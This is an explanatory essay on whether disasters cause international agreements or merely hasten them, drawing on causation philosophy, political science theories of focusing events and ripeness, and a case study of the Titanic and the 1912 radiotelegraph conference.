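# Do disasters cause international agreements, or only decide when they come?

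## What is the difference between causing an agreement and timing it?

Many international agreements follow disasters. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-destroying chemicals, in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. People often infer that the discovery caused the treaty. Critics reply that in the best-known cases the science, the talks or the industrial substitutes already existed, and the shock only determined when the agreement came. The dispute also matters for present policy, because some people expect an AI "warning shot" to bring states to an agreement. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act.

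In this debate, "disaster" covers sudden harmful events, near misses, and alarming discoveries such as the ozone hole. "Cause" has several meanings, so two people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about whether the disaster caused the treaty.

### From agenda to entry into force

A treaty usually passes through seven stages, and a disaster can act at any of them.

- Agenda: governments begin to treat a problem as a matter for joint action.
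- Negotiating mandate: an international body, or a group of states, authorises talks and sets their scope, including whether the result should be binding.
- Draft text: negotiators write the articles and bargain over them.
- Adoption: a conference fixes the final wording, by consensus or by vote. At this point the treaty binds nobody.
- Signature: a state shows that it means to join. For most large treaties this does not yet commit the state to the terms, though it should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime.
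- Ratification: a state formally consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament.
- Entry into force: the treaty becomes law for the states that have ratified it, typically once a set number have done so.

A disaster's possible effects depend on what stage the agreement has reached. If nobody has yet discussed the problem, a disaster can put it on the agenda, but drafting may still take years. A disaster in the week before a conference can change votes on an existing text. After adoption, a disaster can speed up ratification or bring in reluctant states, but changing the wording then requires an amendment or a new treaty.

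### Four effects

Suppose several governments have talked for years about a convention that would require states to bring dead satellites down from orbit. Then two satellites collide, and the fragments destroy a third that weather forecasters rely on. After the collision, the governments adopt a convention.

The collision had an existence effect if, without it, states would have reached no agreement within the period considered. This would be true if the main launching states had refused to open talks and had no other reason to change their minds. The collision had a timing effect if it brought forward an agreement that was coming anyway. This would be true if negotiators had a nearly finished draft and a conference planned for four years later, but met within months because of the collision. A ripe agreement is one that states would have concluded within a stated number of years even without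 the disaster.

A content effect is a change in how strict an agreement's terms are or whether they are binding. For example, a draft might allow 25 years for removing a dead satellite, and the final text only five. A participation effect is a change in which states join or how fast they ratify.

One disaster can have some of these effects without the others. The conference might have met on schedule and adopted the text already agreed, while the collision persuaded a launching state to join that had meant to stay away. The collision would then have had only a participation effect. A disaster can also lead to an earlier but weaker treaty, if governments in a hurry drop the articles they cannot settle. Adoption may even come three years earlier without bringing entry into force forward, because the treaty needs ratification by a state whose position the collision did not change.

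Existence and timing effects are harder to judge when a disaster also changes an agreement's content. Suppose that states would have adopted a voluntary declaration in 2035 without the collision, but with it they adopt a binding treaty in 2031. Someone who counts any agreement will see a timing effect of four years and a content effect. Someone who counts only binding agreements will see an existence effect, if no binding treaty would otherwise have followed within the period. Both have the facts right, so anyone who claims that a disaster caused or hastened an agreement has to specify what counts as the agreement and which stage marks its date.

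### Two dates and a horizon

Let T1 be the date on which states agreed, given the disaster, and T0 the date on which they would have agreed without it. Both can be dated by the agreement's adoption. Historians can look up T1, but they have to argue for T0 because it never happened.

T1 is the date the agreement was reached, and T0 is the date it would have been reached without the disaster. If T0 is later than T1, the disaster had a timing effect of T0 − T1. If T0 is beyond a chosen horizon, say 20 years after the disaster, the disaster had an existence effect over that horizon. If the two dates are the same, the disaster did not change the date, though it may have changed the agreement's content or participation. T0 can also be earlier than T1, because a disaster can delay an agreement by distracting governments or damaging relations between them.

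Nobody knows T0 exactly, so it makes more sense to think in yearly chances. Suppose that without the collision, states have a 5% chance of adopting the satellite convention in any year in which they have not yet adopted it. The chance of no agreement after n years is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% after five years, so the chance of agreement is 23%. Now suppose that the collision raises the yearly chance to 50% for two years, after which attention fades and it returns to 5%. The chance of no agreement after five years becomes 0.5² × 0.95³, or 21%, so the chance of agreement is 79%. After 20 years, the chance of no agreement is 36% without the collision and 10% with it.

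| Years after the collision | Chance of agreement without it | Chance of agreement with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 75% | 65 points |
| 5 | 23% | 79% | 56 points |
| 10 | 40% | 83% | 43 points |
| 20 | 64% | 90% | 26 points |
| 50 | 92% | 98% | 6 points |

Each row considers the same collision over a different time horizon. Over five years, the collision looks like the reason a convention exists, but over fifty it seems only to have determined when the convention came.

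In a single past case, whether a disaster caused an agreement or only hastened it also depends on the time horizon. Suppose states adopt the convention in the first year after the collision, and that without the collision they would have had a 5% chance of adopting it each year. There is then a 77% chance that they would otherwise have waited more than five years, a 36% chance of more than 20 years, and an 8% chance of more than 50. A historian with a five-year horizon will conclude that the collision probably caused the convention, while one with a 50-year horizon and the same beliefs about the world will conclude that it almost certainly only hastened it. The claim that an agreement "was coming anyway" is therefore incomplete without a number of years.

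Averages avoid the choice of a horizon. In the example the average wait for agreement falls from 20 years to six and a half.

The example assumes that the yearly chance of agreement stays at 5%, so that states agree sooner or later in almost every history. If interest fades instead, and the chance starts at 5% and halves every year, the chance that states ever agree without the collision is only about 10%. The collision's likely effect is then on whether an agreement exists rather than when it comes, however long the horizon. Critics who call an agreement ripe therefore need evidence that the pressure behind it existed the day before the disaster and would have lasted without the disaster.

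### Is hastening a kind of causing?

Critics who say that a disaster "only set the date" of an agreement assume that making an event happen earlier does not count as causing it. Philosophers have debated that assumption for decades, mostly using the example of a forest fire.

Bennett (1987), in *Event-causation*, imagined heavy rain in April followed by electrical storms in May and June. Lightning sets a forest on fire in June, but without the rain the forest would have burned in May. The counterfactual analysis of causation, in its simplest form, holds that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. On that analysis, the rain caused the June fire if a fire in May would have been a different event. Bennett found that conclusion unacceptable because the rain only delayed the fire. Yet people do call lightning the cause of a fire without asking whether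 the forest would have burned in some later year. People generally accept events that hasten an outcome as its causes, but not events that delay it, and Bennett called this the asymmetry fact. On his account, to cause a fire is to make something burn "at a certain time rather than later or never".

If Bennett is right, critics of disaster stories can't say that a disaster "only" decided when a treaty came. On his account, the disaster caused the treaty if, without it, the treaty would have come later, even by three years, or never. The four-effects vocabulary distinguishes these two cases, which his formula groups together.

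Bennett also thought that the asymmetry refuted the counterfactual analysis. To deny that the rain caused the fire, a defender of the analysis must hold that the June fire could have happened in May and still been the same fire. To count lightning that hastens a fire as a cause of it, the defender must hold that a May fire could not have happened in June and still been the same fire. Together, these claims imply that the June fire is identical with the May fire but the May fire is not identical with the June fire, which is a contradiction.

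David Lewis, the analysis's best-known advocate, replied in *Causation as Influence* (2000) by widening what counts as dependence. His example was Ned Kelly, an Australian outlaw who was hanged. Kelly would have died sooner or later anyway, but nobody concludes that the hanging did not cause his death. When an event happens, as well as whether it happens, can depend on whether another event does. L. A. Paul had proposed in 1998 that an effect depends on a cause if, without the cause, the effect would not have occurred or would have occurred later. Lewis counted any difference in time, earlier or later, so that delayers are causes too, and he also counted differences in manner. He noted that Bennett had already given up the asymmetry in a 1988 book.

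The reluctance to blame the rain still needs explaining. Lewis, citing Penelope Mackie's 1992 article on the question, suggested that a delayer often prevents an early version of an event and thereby causes a late one, and that people who think they must choose between "caused" and "prevented" choose "prevented". Another defence is that delayers are causes and it merely sounds odd to call them that. Bennett answered this in 1987. Suppose a nurse's therapy saves a patient from a stroke in the morning, and the patient has one a month later. If "the therapy caused the stroke" meant only that the therapy affected the stroke's date, the sentence would not hint that the nurse did harm, but it plainly does.

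Lewis's view counts anything that changes the time or manner of an event as a cause, so a dinner that slows a poison's passage into the blood is among the causes of the victim's death. He accepted this and answered that influence comes in degrees, so people can ignore the trivial cases. On his view, a disaster that moved a treaty's signing ceremony by a week is a cause of the treaty, but a minor one. His phrase "how and when and whether" also corresponds closely to the four effects. "Whether" matches existence, "when" matches timing, and "how" matches content and participation.

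Degrees of influence do not explain why some events that hasten others look like causes and some do not. A teacher plans a trip to Greece in October, but the timetable changes and she goes in September instead. The change hastened the trip, yet she went in spite of it. One explanation is based on how easily an event could have failed to happen, which philosophers call its security. A goal from a free kick that only just goes in is insecure, while one from a ball rolled into an empty net is secure. On this account, an earlier event counts as a cause only if the later one would have been less secure without it. Lightning in May makes a fire more secure, because without it the fire would depend on the June storm. April rain makes the fire less secure because it removes one of two chances for it to start, and the new timetable likewise removes one of the teacher's two chances to travel.

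The most useful idea in the debate for judging disasters is security, which measures how different circumstances would have to be for an event not to happen. Suppose that delegates plan to adopt the satellite convention in October, and that a flood at the conference centre forces them to meet in September or not at all. The flood hastened the convention, but it would be absurd to say that the flood caused it. The collision moved the date and also made failure less likely. In the worked example, the chance of having no convention after 20 years falls from 36% to 10%, though the comparison is loose because security is not quite a probability. If a treaty is already so certain that a disaster only moves the ceremony from Friday to Wednesday, its security does not change, and the critics are right to say that the disaster did not cause it.

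Computer scientists who study causation reach a similar conclusion by stating causal claims more precisely. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, gave the forest three possible outcomes: no fire, a fire in May, or a fire in June. Under their definition, the April rain does not cause the forest to burn, but it does cause it to burn in June rather than May. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares several rival definitions and reaches the same two conclusions. Much depends on how the outcomes are defined. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) adds a camper who will go to the forest unless it burns in May, and whose visit will start a fire in June. With a single variable for "the fire", the equations are circular, and starting a June fire would make the camper set off at the beginning of June. Using separate variables for May and June avoids this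 absurd result. For treaties, the equivalent is to treat "agreement by 2030" and "agreement by 2050" as separate outcomes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* gives the general form of these claims as "c causes e rather than e*". Each of the four effects fits this form. The collision caused a convention in 2031 rather than in 2035, or a convention rather than none by 2050, or a binding text rather than a voluntary one, or a convention with the main launching states rather than without them. Sartorio (2006), in *On Causing Something to Happen in a Certain Way*, discusses influences that shape how an event happens without causing it to happen, and a pure content effect is one of these. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is a single causal relation and thinks philosophers should describe the many ways events can be connected. That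 seems the right advice for treaties. A defender who means "rather than none by 1990" and a critic who means "rather than none ever" don't disagree until one of them addresses the other's alternative.

People can tell causing an event from changing its timing, but not reliably. In *Identifying “when” and “whether” causation*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 120 people a steady stream of events, either planes taking off or someone picking strawberries. An alarm sounded after ten seconds, and for the next twenty the stream might gain extra events, lose some, or have some arrive early or late. Hastening events makes the rate rise and then dip, because the early events are missing from their usual places, while adding events makes it rise without a dip. When events were added, 41% of answers were correct and 37% said that events had been hastened. Another 120 people, who saw the whole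 sequence on a timeline, got about 59% of answers right overall, compared with just under half for the first group. A follow-up, *Temporal and Existential Causation* (2026), reports six experiments with a similar contrast, and attributes it to people using quick perception when they watch events live and slower counterfactual reasoning when they see a timeline.

One explanation Gong and colleagues offer for the errors is that viewers could reasonably suppose the extra events would otherwise have happened after the clip ended. Historians of treaties face the same problem. If they follow events for 20 years after a disaster, they cannot tell a treaty that would never have existed without the disaster from one that would have come in year 30 anyway. They also cannot look for a dip in the rate of events, because a single treaty has no rate.

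### When the date matters

A disaster that only makes a treaty come earlier can still matter a great deal, just as most medicine is valuable even though it can only delay death. The value of an earlier treaty depends on what happens in the years between T1 and T0.

If the harm is the same every year, the total grows in proportion to the delay. Often the total grows faster, because the yearly harm rises. Dead satellites stay in orbit and new ones join them, so each year without a convention starts with more of them than the last. Suppose the damage is 100 million dollars in the first year and rises by 10% a year, and a convention would stop all of it. A five-year delay then costs about 610 million dollars, and a ten-year delay costs about 1.6 billion, which is 2.6 times as much.

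The date matters even more when the harm is irreversible. Suppose that each year without a convention brings a 5% chance of a chain of collisions that makes a whole band of orbits unusable for generations. Over a ten-year delay, the chance of at least one such chain is about 40%. If it happens in year eight, a convention in year ten comes too late to prevent it.

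## How could a disaster change whether states agree?

In the worked example, the collision raised the yearly chance of a satellite convention from 5% to 50% for two years. Political scientists have several explanations of how a disaster could do that. In some, the disaster only helps proposals that already exist. In others, it changes what governments want, or leads them to set up a body that can write a treaty later. The explanations therefore make different predictions about disasters that strike before anyone has done the groundwork. Groundwork means whatever exists before a disaster and helps governments agree after it, such as a draft text, a negotiating mandate, a competent organisation, agreed science or affordable substitutes.

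### Problems, solutions and politics

Kingdon (1984), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, asked why governments suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. He drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and described three streams that develop largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to believe that a condition needs action because of a statistic, a failing programme or a dramatic event. In the policy stream, specialists write, combine and discard proposals, and those that remain tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organised interests.

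When the streams come together, a policy window opens, a short period when governments can adopt a proposal that opponents had blocked. The people who exploit these windows, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, spend years promoting a proposal and attach it to whatever problem has just caught attention.

In this model, a disaster supplies a problem but not a proposal, and it changes the politics only if voters or organised interests react. Kingdon listed the lack of an available alternative among the reasons windows close, so his model predicts that a disaster without groundwork will produce speeches and inquiries but no treaty. That prediction partly supports the critics, since any treaty that follows must have drawn on earlier work. But it doesn't show that the treaty was ripe, because a finished draft can lie unused for decades if no window opens.

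In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, is concentrated in one place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The last condition matters because it gives the defenders of existing policy no time to prepare. Birkland compared how the US Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A community of seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for prevention. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress dealt with them mainly as a matter of relief. This evidence suggests that the amount of damage is a poor guide to what a disaster will change, and that much depends on whether organised people are ready to use it.

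### Loosened constraints

Kingdon and Birkland studied one national government, but scholars who study institutions more broadly also distinguish the event from its result. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. A period can meet this definition even if nothing changes, as when a government has several options for a few months and then restores the old arrangement.

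In *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, Soifer (2012) distinguished permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints that normally keep an institution as it is, from productive conditions, which determine what replaces it.

| | Productive conditions absent | Productive conditions present |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissive conditions absent** | No change | Gradual change |
| **Permissive conditions present** | Crisis without change | Critical juncture with a lasting result |

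In the satellite example, the collision is a permissive condition if it makes the launching states stop refusing to talk, and a nearly finished draft is a productive condition. If the convention needed both, states would not have adopted it without the collision, so the draft would not be evidence against the disaster's role, though critics of disaster stories often treat it that way. To show that the collision only set the date, these critics have to show that something else would have loosened the constraints within the period considered, or that gradual change would have led to the same text.

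Under Soifer's scheme, a disaster without groundwork should usually end as a crisis without change. But historians can easily label the conditions once they know the result. *Continuity and change in international institutions*, a thesis on the United Nations environment regime, calls the leading theories of shocks, junctures and windows "overwhelmingly descriptive". One remedy is to compare places that suffered the same shock. Kuipers, Bezes and Fleischer, in *Transboundary crises as critical junctures*, propose to do this for national reforms after Chernobyl and the attacks of 11 September 2001. If countries responded differently to the same event, the event alone cannot explain their responses.

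### Shocks during treaty negotiations

Oran Young, a political scientist who studied Arctic and environmental agreements, brought shocks into the theory of treaty-making. He wrote about regimes, the agreed rules and procedures that govern how states behave on a particular issue. Young (1982) listed three pressures that change existing regimes: internal contradictions, shifts in power and outside forces. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he extended the idea of outside forces to new regimes, proposing that outside shocks or crises raise the chance that negotiations will succeed. His hypothesis concerns talks that states are already trying to conclude, so it predicts little about the effect of a disaster when no such talks are under way.

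In *Polar politics*, Young and Osherenko (1993) tested the same hypotheses about power, interests, knowledge and outside events on five Arctic cases. Four had produced regimes: the 1911 convention on North Pacific fur seals, the 1920 treaty on the Svalbard archipelago, the 1973 polar bear agreement and the ozone treaties. The fifth, Arctic haze, had not. The cases gave little support to the theory that a dominant state must impose a regime, though American influence was strong in the ozone talks. All five suggested that events and circumstances outside the issue under negotiation were important because they created periods when states could agree.

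That finding is broader than Young's hypothesis about shocks, and some evidence points the other way. Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, recall that the outbreak of the First World War stopped the Svalbard talks for six years, and that the regime of 1920 differed radically from the proposals of 1914. The war thus delayed the agreement and changed its content. They also describe an outside circumstance that helped but was not a disaster. In the 1970s the Soviet Union wanted to show a cooperative spirit in wider talks on European security, and this gave the impetus for a 1979 convention on air pollution.

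Five cases with a single failure also cannot show that shocks raise the chance of success. To show that, researchers would need to know how often talks fail after a shock and how often they succeed without one. The polar bear agreement followed years of growing concern about hunting, and no sudden event prompted it. Levy and colleagues conclude from such variety that states can reach a regime in several ways, and that searching for necessary conditions is likely to be fruitless.

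A disaster might also help by giving governments a shared date to prepare for. Manulak (2022) argues in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on reforming environmental institutions, that each government is reluctant to prepare for renegotiation until it expects the others to do the same, because preparing means paying for analysis, consulting ministries and settling a position. A visible crisis can create that expectation, but so can an anniversary. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro marked 20 years since the first UN environment conference. No shock explains its timing, yet the process produced three conventions. More than a third of the UN's global environmental treaties date from two two-year periods, one in the early 1970s and the other in the early 1990s.

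If a disaster only helps states coordinate, it changes when they agree, by no more than the wait for the next suitable date. For example, if the satellite convention would otherwise have come at an anniversary conference in 2035, a collision in 2031 brings it forward by at most four years. However, the clustering of treaties is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments may arrange an anniversary conference when they already want to negotiate. A date also does not supply proposals. Manulak notes that the reforms adopted at Rio had been prominent for at least five years.

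### Zartman's ripe moments

I. William Zartman, who studies mediation in wars and other conflicts, used "ripe" in a different sense. In *Ripe for Resolution* (1985) and later in *The Timing of Peace Initiatives* (2001), he argued that negotiations begin when two conditions hold. Each side believes it is in a mutually hurting stalemate, in which it cannot win and finds it painful to continue. Each also sees a way out, meaning it thinks that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one. Zartman linked the stalemate to a catastrophe that is approaching, has just happened or has been narrowly avoided. The catastrophe makes both sides expect the pain to rise sharply if they carry on.

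Ripeness, in Zartman's sense, is a state of mind among the parties, and a disaster can create it. An agreement can also be called ripe if it was coming anyway. Two enemies who start talking only because a near miss frightened them are at a ripe moment in Zartman's sense, but their agreement was not coming anyway.

Zartman's theory requires less groundwork than Kingdon's. The parties need to believe that a solution exists, but nobody has to have drafted it. A disaster could therefore start talks even where no proposal existed, provided that it hurts both sides and neither expects to win. Ripeness in this sense is necessary for talks to begin but does not guarantee that they succeed. The theory becomes circular if analysts infer ripeness from the fact that talks began. Zartman responded by looking for independent evidence, such as leaders' statements that they were stuck and suffering. Joakim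 Kreutz later used statistics to test whether natural disasters create ripe moments.

### What a disaster can change besides attention

A disaster can give governments new information about a danger. Suppose that a launching state would have to spend 80 million dollars a year to comply with the satellite convention, and that the convention would fail unless that state joined. The state puts the yearly chance of a ruinous chain of collisions at 1% and its own loss at 5 billion dollars. Its expected loss is 50 million dollars a year, so it refuses to join. After the collision, its engineers raise the estimate to 3%. The expected loss rises to 150 million dollars a year, and joining is now worth the cost.

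When a disaster leads governments to revise their estimate of a danger, the new estimate can last after attention fades. The disaster could therefore lead to an agreement years later, even if no draft existed when it happened. The effect depends on how far the event departs from what governments expected, so a harmless discovery can matter more than a destructive accident. The ozone hole may have had this kind of effect, because scientists' models had not predicted it. Governments that already accept that a danger is serious learn little from a disaster.

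A disaster can also make refusing to agree more politically damaging for a government at home. In Robert Putnam's 1988 theory of two-level games, a government bargains abroad and at home at the same time, and can conclude only agreements that its parliament, industries and voters will accept. After a disaster, opponents of a treaty may lose influence, and voters may punish a government that stays out of it. The effect should be strongest when a text already exists and states only have to join, as when many states ratified the 1999 convention against terrorist financing after 11 September 2001. If there is no text, a government can often satisfy the same public pressure with a national law, which is quicker and needs no foreign consent.

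Near misses between rivals can work differently, by changing what each side believes about the other. The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known possible example. Suppose each of two rivals values mutual restraint at 4 and mutual arming at 2. Arming while the other holds back is worth 3, and holding back while the other arms is worth 0. If each side thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is p, restraint is worth 4p on average and arming is worth 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only when p is above two-thirds. A crisis that raises each side's estimate from 50% to 70% would then change both policies without changing either side's interests.

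The result depends on the payoffs. If a state gets 5 from arming while its rival holds back, arming is better whatever the rival does, and trust alone cannot produce restraint. An agreement then needs inspections or penalties, which take time to design. Levy and colleagues similarly distinguish problems in which states are tempted to cheat, where compliance mechanisms are a central concern, from coordination problems, where they matter much less. Without groundwork, a near miss could therefore still produce a simple agreement that neither side gains by breaking, but it is less likely to lead quickly to a strict arms treaty.

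Governments may also respond to a disaster by creating an organisation to do the missing groundwork for an agreement. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled its oil off the English coast in 1967, they set up a legal committee in the UN's shipping agency to deal with the legal questions raised by the spill. Such a body can collect evidence, draft treaty articles and keep the subject on the agenda after public interest has gone. The first agreement it oversees may be weak, but Levy and colleagues argue that a weak regime with its own procedure for revising rules can become stronger as its members learn. They cite many environmental arrangements as examples.

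This route is the clearest reason to expect an existence effect from a disaster that strikes when nothing has been prepared. The effect is also easy to miss, because a treaty that such a committee finishes ten years later will look like the product of patient work, and a later disaster may get the credit for its adoption.

### When a disaster makes agreement harder

The same events can push states apart. A disaster often has a culprit, who may resist any rule that implies guilt or a duty to pay. Other governments may demand punishment before they will discuss cooperation. In the conflicts Zartman studies, too, greater pain sometimes strengthens the will to fight, because each side comes to see the other as an enemy it cannot settle with. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States and China quarrelled over the origin of the virus, and Manulak finds that rivalry between the great powers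 badly hampered the World Health Organization, the G20 and the UN Security Council.

New information can also make a bargain harder to strike. Before the satellite collision, no state knows whose equipment will suffer next, so each has some reason to accept a fair rule on compensation. Afterwards, one state owns the debris and another has lost its weather forecasts, and both know what each proposed rule would cost them. Good evidence about who was responsible settles the argument over what happened, but it also identifies who would have to pay. Negotiators can reduce the responsible state's resistance by writing rules that apply only to future accidents, which may get them a treaty sooner but make it weaker.

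## How can anyone tell what would have happened without the disaster?

Nobody can look up T0, the date on which states would have agreed without the disaster. Medical researchers can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, but each treaty has only one history. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, wrote that analysts with few cases can either look for a similar real case in which the cause was missing or argue about an imagined one. The claim that a treaty was coming anyway is an argument about an imagined case. So is the claim that the disaster produced the treaty, because it implies that states would not have agreed without the disaster.

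Some historians distrust counterfactual arguments because they see them as speculation. Richard Ned Lebow replied in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) that these arguments differ from ordinary historical explanations only in degree. Both depend on the quality of their assumptions, the logic linking causes to outcomes, and their fit with the evidence.

The sinking of the *Titanic* is a useful test because two agreements followed it. After hitting an iceberg, the British liner sank on 15 April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. That summer, a conference in London revised the international rules for radiotelegraphy, the wireless sending of Morse code. In January 1914, another London conference adopted the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. The evidence that the sinking caused these agreements is very different for each, though people often credit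 it with both.

### Changing as little history as possible

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six standards for counterfactual arguments. An argument should state clearly what changes and what follows. Its assumptions should be compatible with one another. It should alter as few known facts as possible (the minimal-rewrite rule). It should agree with well-supported theories and with known statistical patterns, and it should have implications that researchers can check against other real events.

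Without such rules, people can choose whatever imagined past suits them. Jack S. Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University, notes that political leaders defend their policies by claiming that any other choice would have led to disaster.

In a minimal rewrite of the *Titanic*'s history, the lookout sees the iceberg a minute earlier and the ship steers past it. The ship still has lifeboat places for only about half the people on board, and the law still allows this. A historian who instead imagines a *Titanic* with enough boats must also imagine different safety rules, which removes part of the problem that the 1914 convention addressed.

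If the *Titanic* had arrived safely, other ships would still have sunk, and one of those wrecks might have led to a convention. The *Empress of Ireland*, which sank in the St Lawrence River in May 1914 with the loss of about 1,000 people, would probably have sunk anyway. But the Danish emigrant ship *Norge* sank in 1904 with more than 600 deaths, and no convention followed. Anyone who argues that a later wreck would have replaced the *Titanic* has to explain why the *Norge* did not have the same effect earlier.

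The argument should also spell out each step from the changed fact to the changed outcome, because each uncertain step makes the conclusion less likely to hold. If there are five steps and each has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, all five have a 59% chance of holding. A claim about what governments would have done in the summer of 1912 is therefore safer than one about the 1930s, which depends on more steps.

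### Evidence that each explanation should have left

Process tracing tests a causal claim within a single case by looking for the evidence each step should have left. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, complained that scholars often invoke the method without understanding it or applying it rigorously. His article develops four tests that Stephen Van Evera set out in the 1990s, which differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it.

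- Straw in the wind: the evidence makes the claim slightly more or less likely. Newspapers printed more articles about safety at sea in the year before a treaty, for example.
- Hoop: the claim must pass to survive, but passing proves little. If states were about to adopt a treaty anyway, somebody must have been working on it before the disaster.
- Smoking gun: passing strongly supports the claim, but failing does it little harm. A minister who rejected a treaty in March might write in May that the disaster had changed his mind. Most ministers who change their minds leave no such note.
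- Doubly decisive: the evidence confirms one claim and eliminates its rivals. The secret instructions of every government whose consent was necessary, dated the day before the disaster, might do this for a treaty that was to follow within weeks.

According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, evaluators seldom have doubly decisive evidence. Historians of treaties rarely have it either, so most of their cases rest on several weaker clues.

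If an agreement was already likely before the disaster, there should be dated signs of it from that time, such as a mandate to negotiate, a conference date or successive drafts. Governments' positions should also have been moving closer together. A draft that negotiators left untouched for ten years is much weaker evidence than one that had fewer disputed passages after every meeting.

One sign that an agreement needed the disaster is that governments refused it beforehand and accepted it afterwards, especially if they changed their minds for reasons connected with the disaster. Another is that the final text contains clauses that appear in no earlier draft. But a government may also change its mind because it lost an election, and negotiators often add clauses at the last minute without any disaster.

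### The radio conference of 1912

Governments had planned the radiotelegraph conference well before the sinking. It opened on 4 June 1912, according to *International Radiotelegraph Conference (London, 1912)*, a page by ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. That was only 50 days after the sinking, which can make the conference look like a response to it.

Twenty-seven countries signed the first international radiotelegraph convention in Berlin in November 1906. It required each conference to set the time and place of the next. Governments that wanted extra votes for their colonies at the next conference had to apply at least six months before it met. For a June 1912 opening, the deadline was in early December 1911, more than four months before the Titanic sank.

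More direct evidence comes from the Government Printing Office's *International Radio Telegraph Convention of Berlin* (1912), an American edition of the 1906 text with the amendments that governments had proposed for London. Italy wanted the new convention to cover radio on airships and aeroplanes. It explained that it had not drafted precise rules because it did not expect the conference to meet until June 1912, and practical experience would provide more information by then. Italy would hardly have written that a few weeks before the opening, so it was presumably writing before the sinking. The sinking therefore did not cause the meeting, and nothing suggests that it changed the date.

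The sinking of the *Titanic* could still have changed what the delegates agreed. According to a 1912 account of the conference in the *Journal télégraphique*, published by the ITU's predecessor, the sinking had obliged them to ask whether new rules could make rescue easier. A cable report of 8 July, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, lists several results that look like lessons from the disaster. Ships would need a reserve source of power to keep the radio working for at least six hours if the engines stopped. First-class ships would need operators on continuous duty. On second-class ships that could not keep a permanent watch, operators would have to listen for the first ten minutes of every hour.

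Two of these rules resemble proposals in the American edition. Australia had asked for a battery that could run a ship's radio at full power for six hours without the ship's dynamos. Italy had asked for every ship under way to keep an operator at the radio for the first 15 minutes of each hour. Italy argued that the 1906 convention required stations to answer distress calls but did not require anyone to be listening. The edition does not date the proposals individually, so Australia's could have come after the sinking. That seems unlikely, since the American translators worked from a French edition already published in Berne.

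The continuous watch is more likely to be an effect of the disaster on the agreement's content, because it goes well beyond what Italy had requested. The delegates also recommended, but did not require, that governments make radio compulsory on certain classes of ship. The *Journal télégraphique* mentions doubts about whether a radio conference had the authority to require this. The idea was not new, since a US law of 1910 already required radio on many passenger ships leaving American ports. A full comparison would have to cover all the proposals, which the Bureau international de l'Union télégraphique in Berne published in *Documents de la Conférence radiotélégraphique internationale de Londres* (1913).

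It is harder to tell whether the disaster ended opposition to communication between different radio systems. In 1906, 21 of the 27 signatories also signed a supplementary agreement that required ships to exchange messages whatever make of radio they carried. Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not sign it. In 1912 the conference fully accepted the principle of free communication between different systems. The disaster may have changed the six countries' minds, but their opposition may also have been fading for years. Italy had said in 1906 that it could not ratify even the main convention until its contracts with the Marconi company, the leading radio firm, expired, or until an earlier date if it could negotiate one. Australia, a British dominion, had proposed a similar rule on communication between ships in the same document as its battery proposal.

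The order of events in the United States is clearer. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, recounts how the Senate failed to ratify the Berlin convention in 1908. It approved the convention in 1912, the year of the sinking, but a press report from just after the sinking, reproduced on the website earlyradiohistory.us, puts the approval "about two weeks" earlier. The disaster therefore cannot explain that vote, although the shared year makes it look like a participation effect. The disaster may well have helped later American laws on radio, and the same report describes it as having overwhelmed opponents of radio regulation.

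### Putting odds on the evidence

Bayes's rule gives a way to combine such clues. In its simplest form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely one hypothesis is compared with another before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding that evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the second is true. Evidence that is equally likely under both has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, however vivid it is.

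The calculation needs two hypotheses that cannot both be true. The timing hypothesis is that, even without the sinking, states would have adopted the 1912 radio agreement within five years, so the sinking affected at most its date. The cause hypothesis is that they would not have adopted it in that time. The probabilities below are invented to show the method.

Suppose a historian starts with even odds between two possibilities: the agreement needed the disaster, or it was coming anyway and the disaster only affected its timing. The historian then learns that governments had set the conference date before the disaster. If the agreement was coming anyway, an early date was very likely, say 0.9. If the agreement needed the disaster, governments might still have scheduled a conference that would otherwise have failed, so the historian gives the early date a probability of 0.3. The early date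 is therefore 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 times as likely if the agreement was coming anyway, and the odds move from even to 3 to 1 that the disaster only affected the timing.

Now suppose the historian searches every earlier proposal and finds no mention of the continuous watch. Negotiators sometimes add a clause late to an agreement that is nearly ready, so the probability of this finding is perhaps 0.2 if the disaster decided only the timing. If the disaster was a cause, the probability is higher, say 0.6. The ratio is 0.2 / 0.6, or one-third, which brings the odds back to even.

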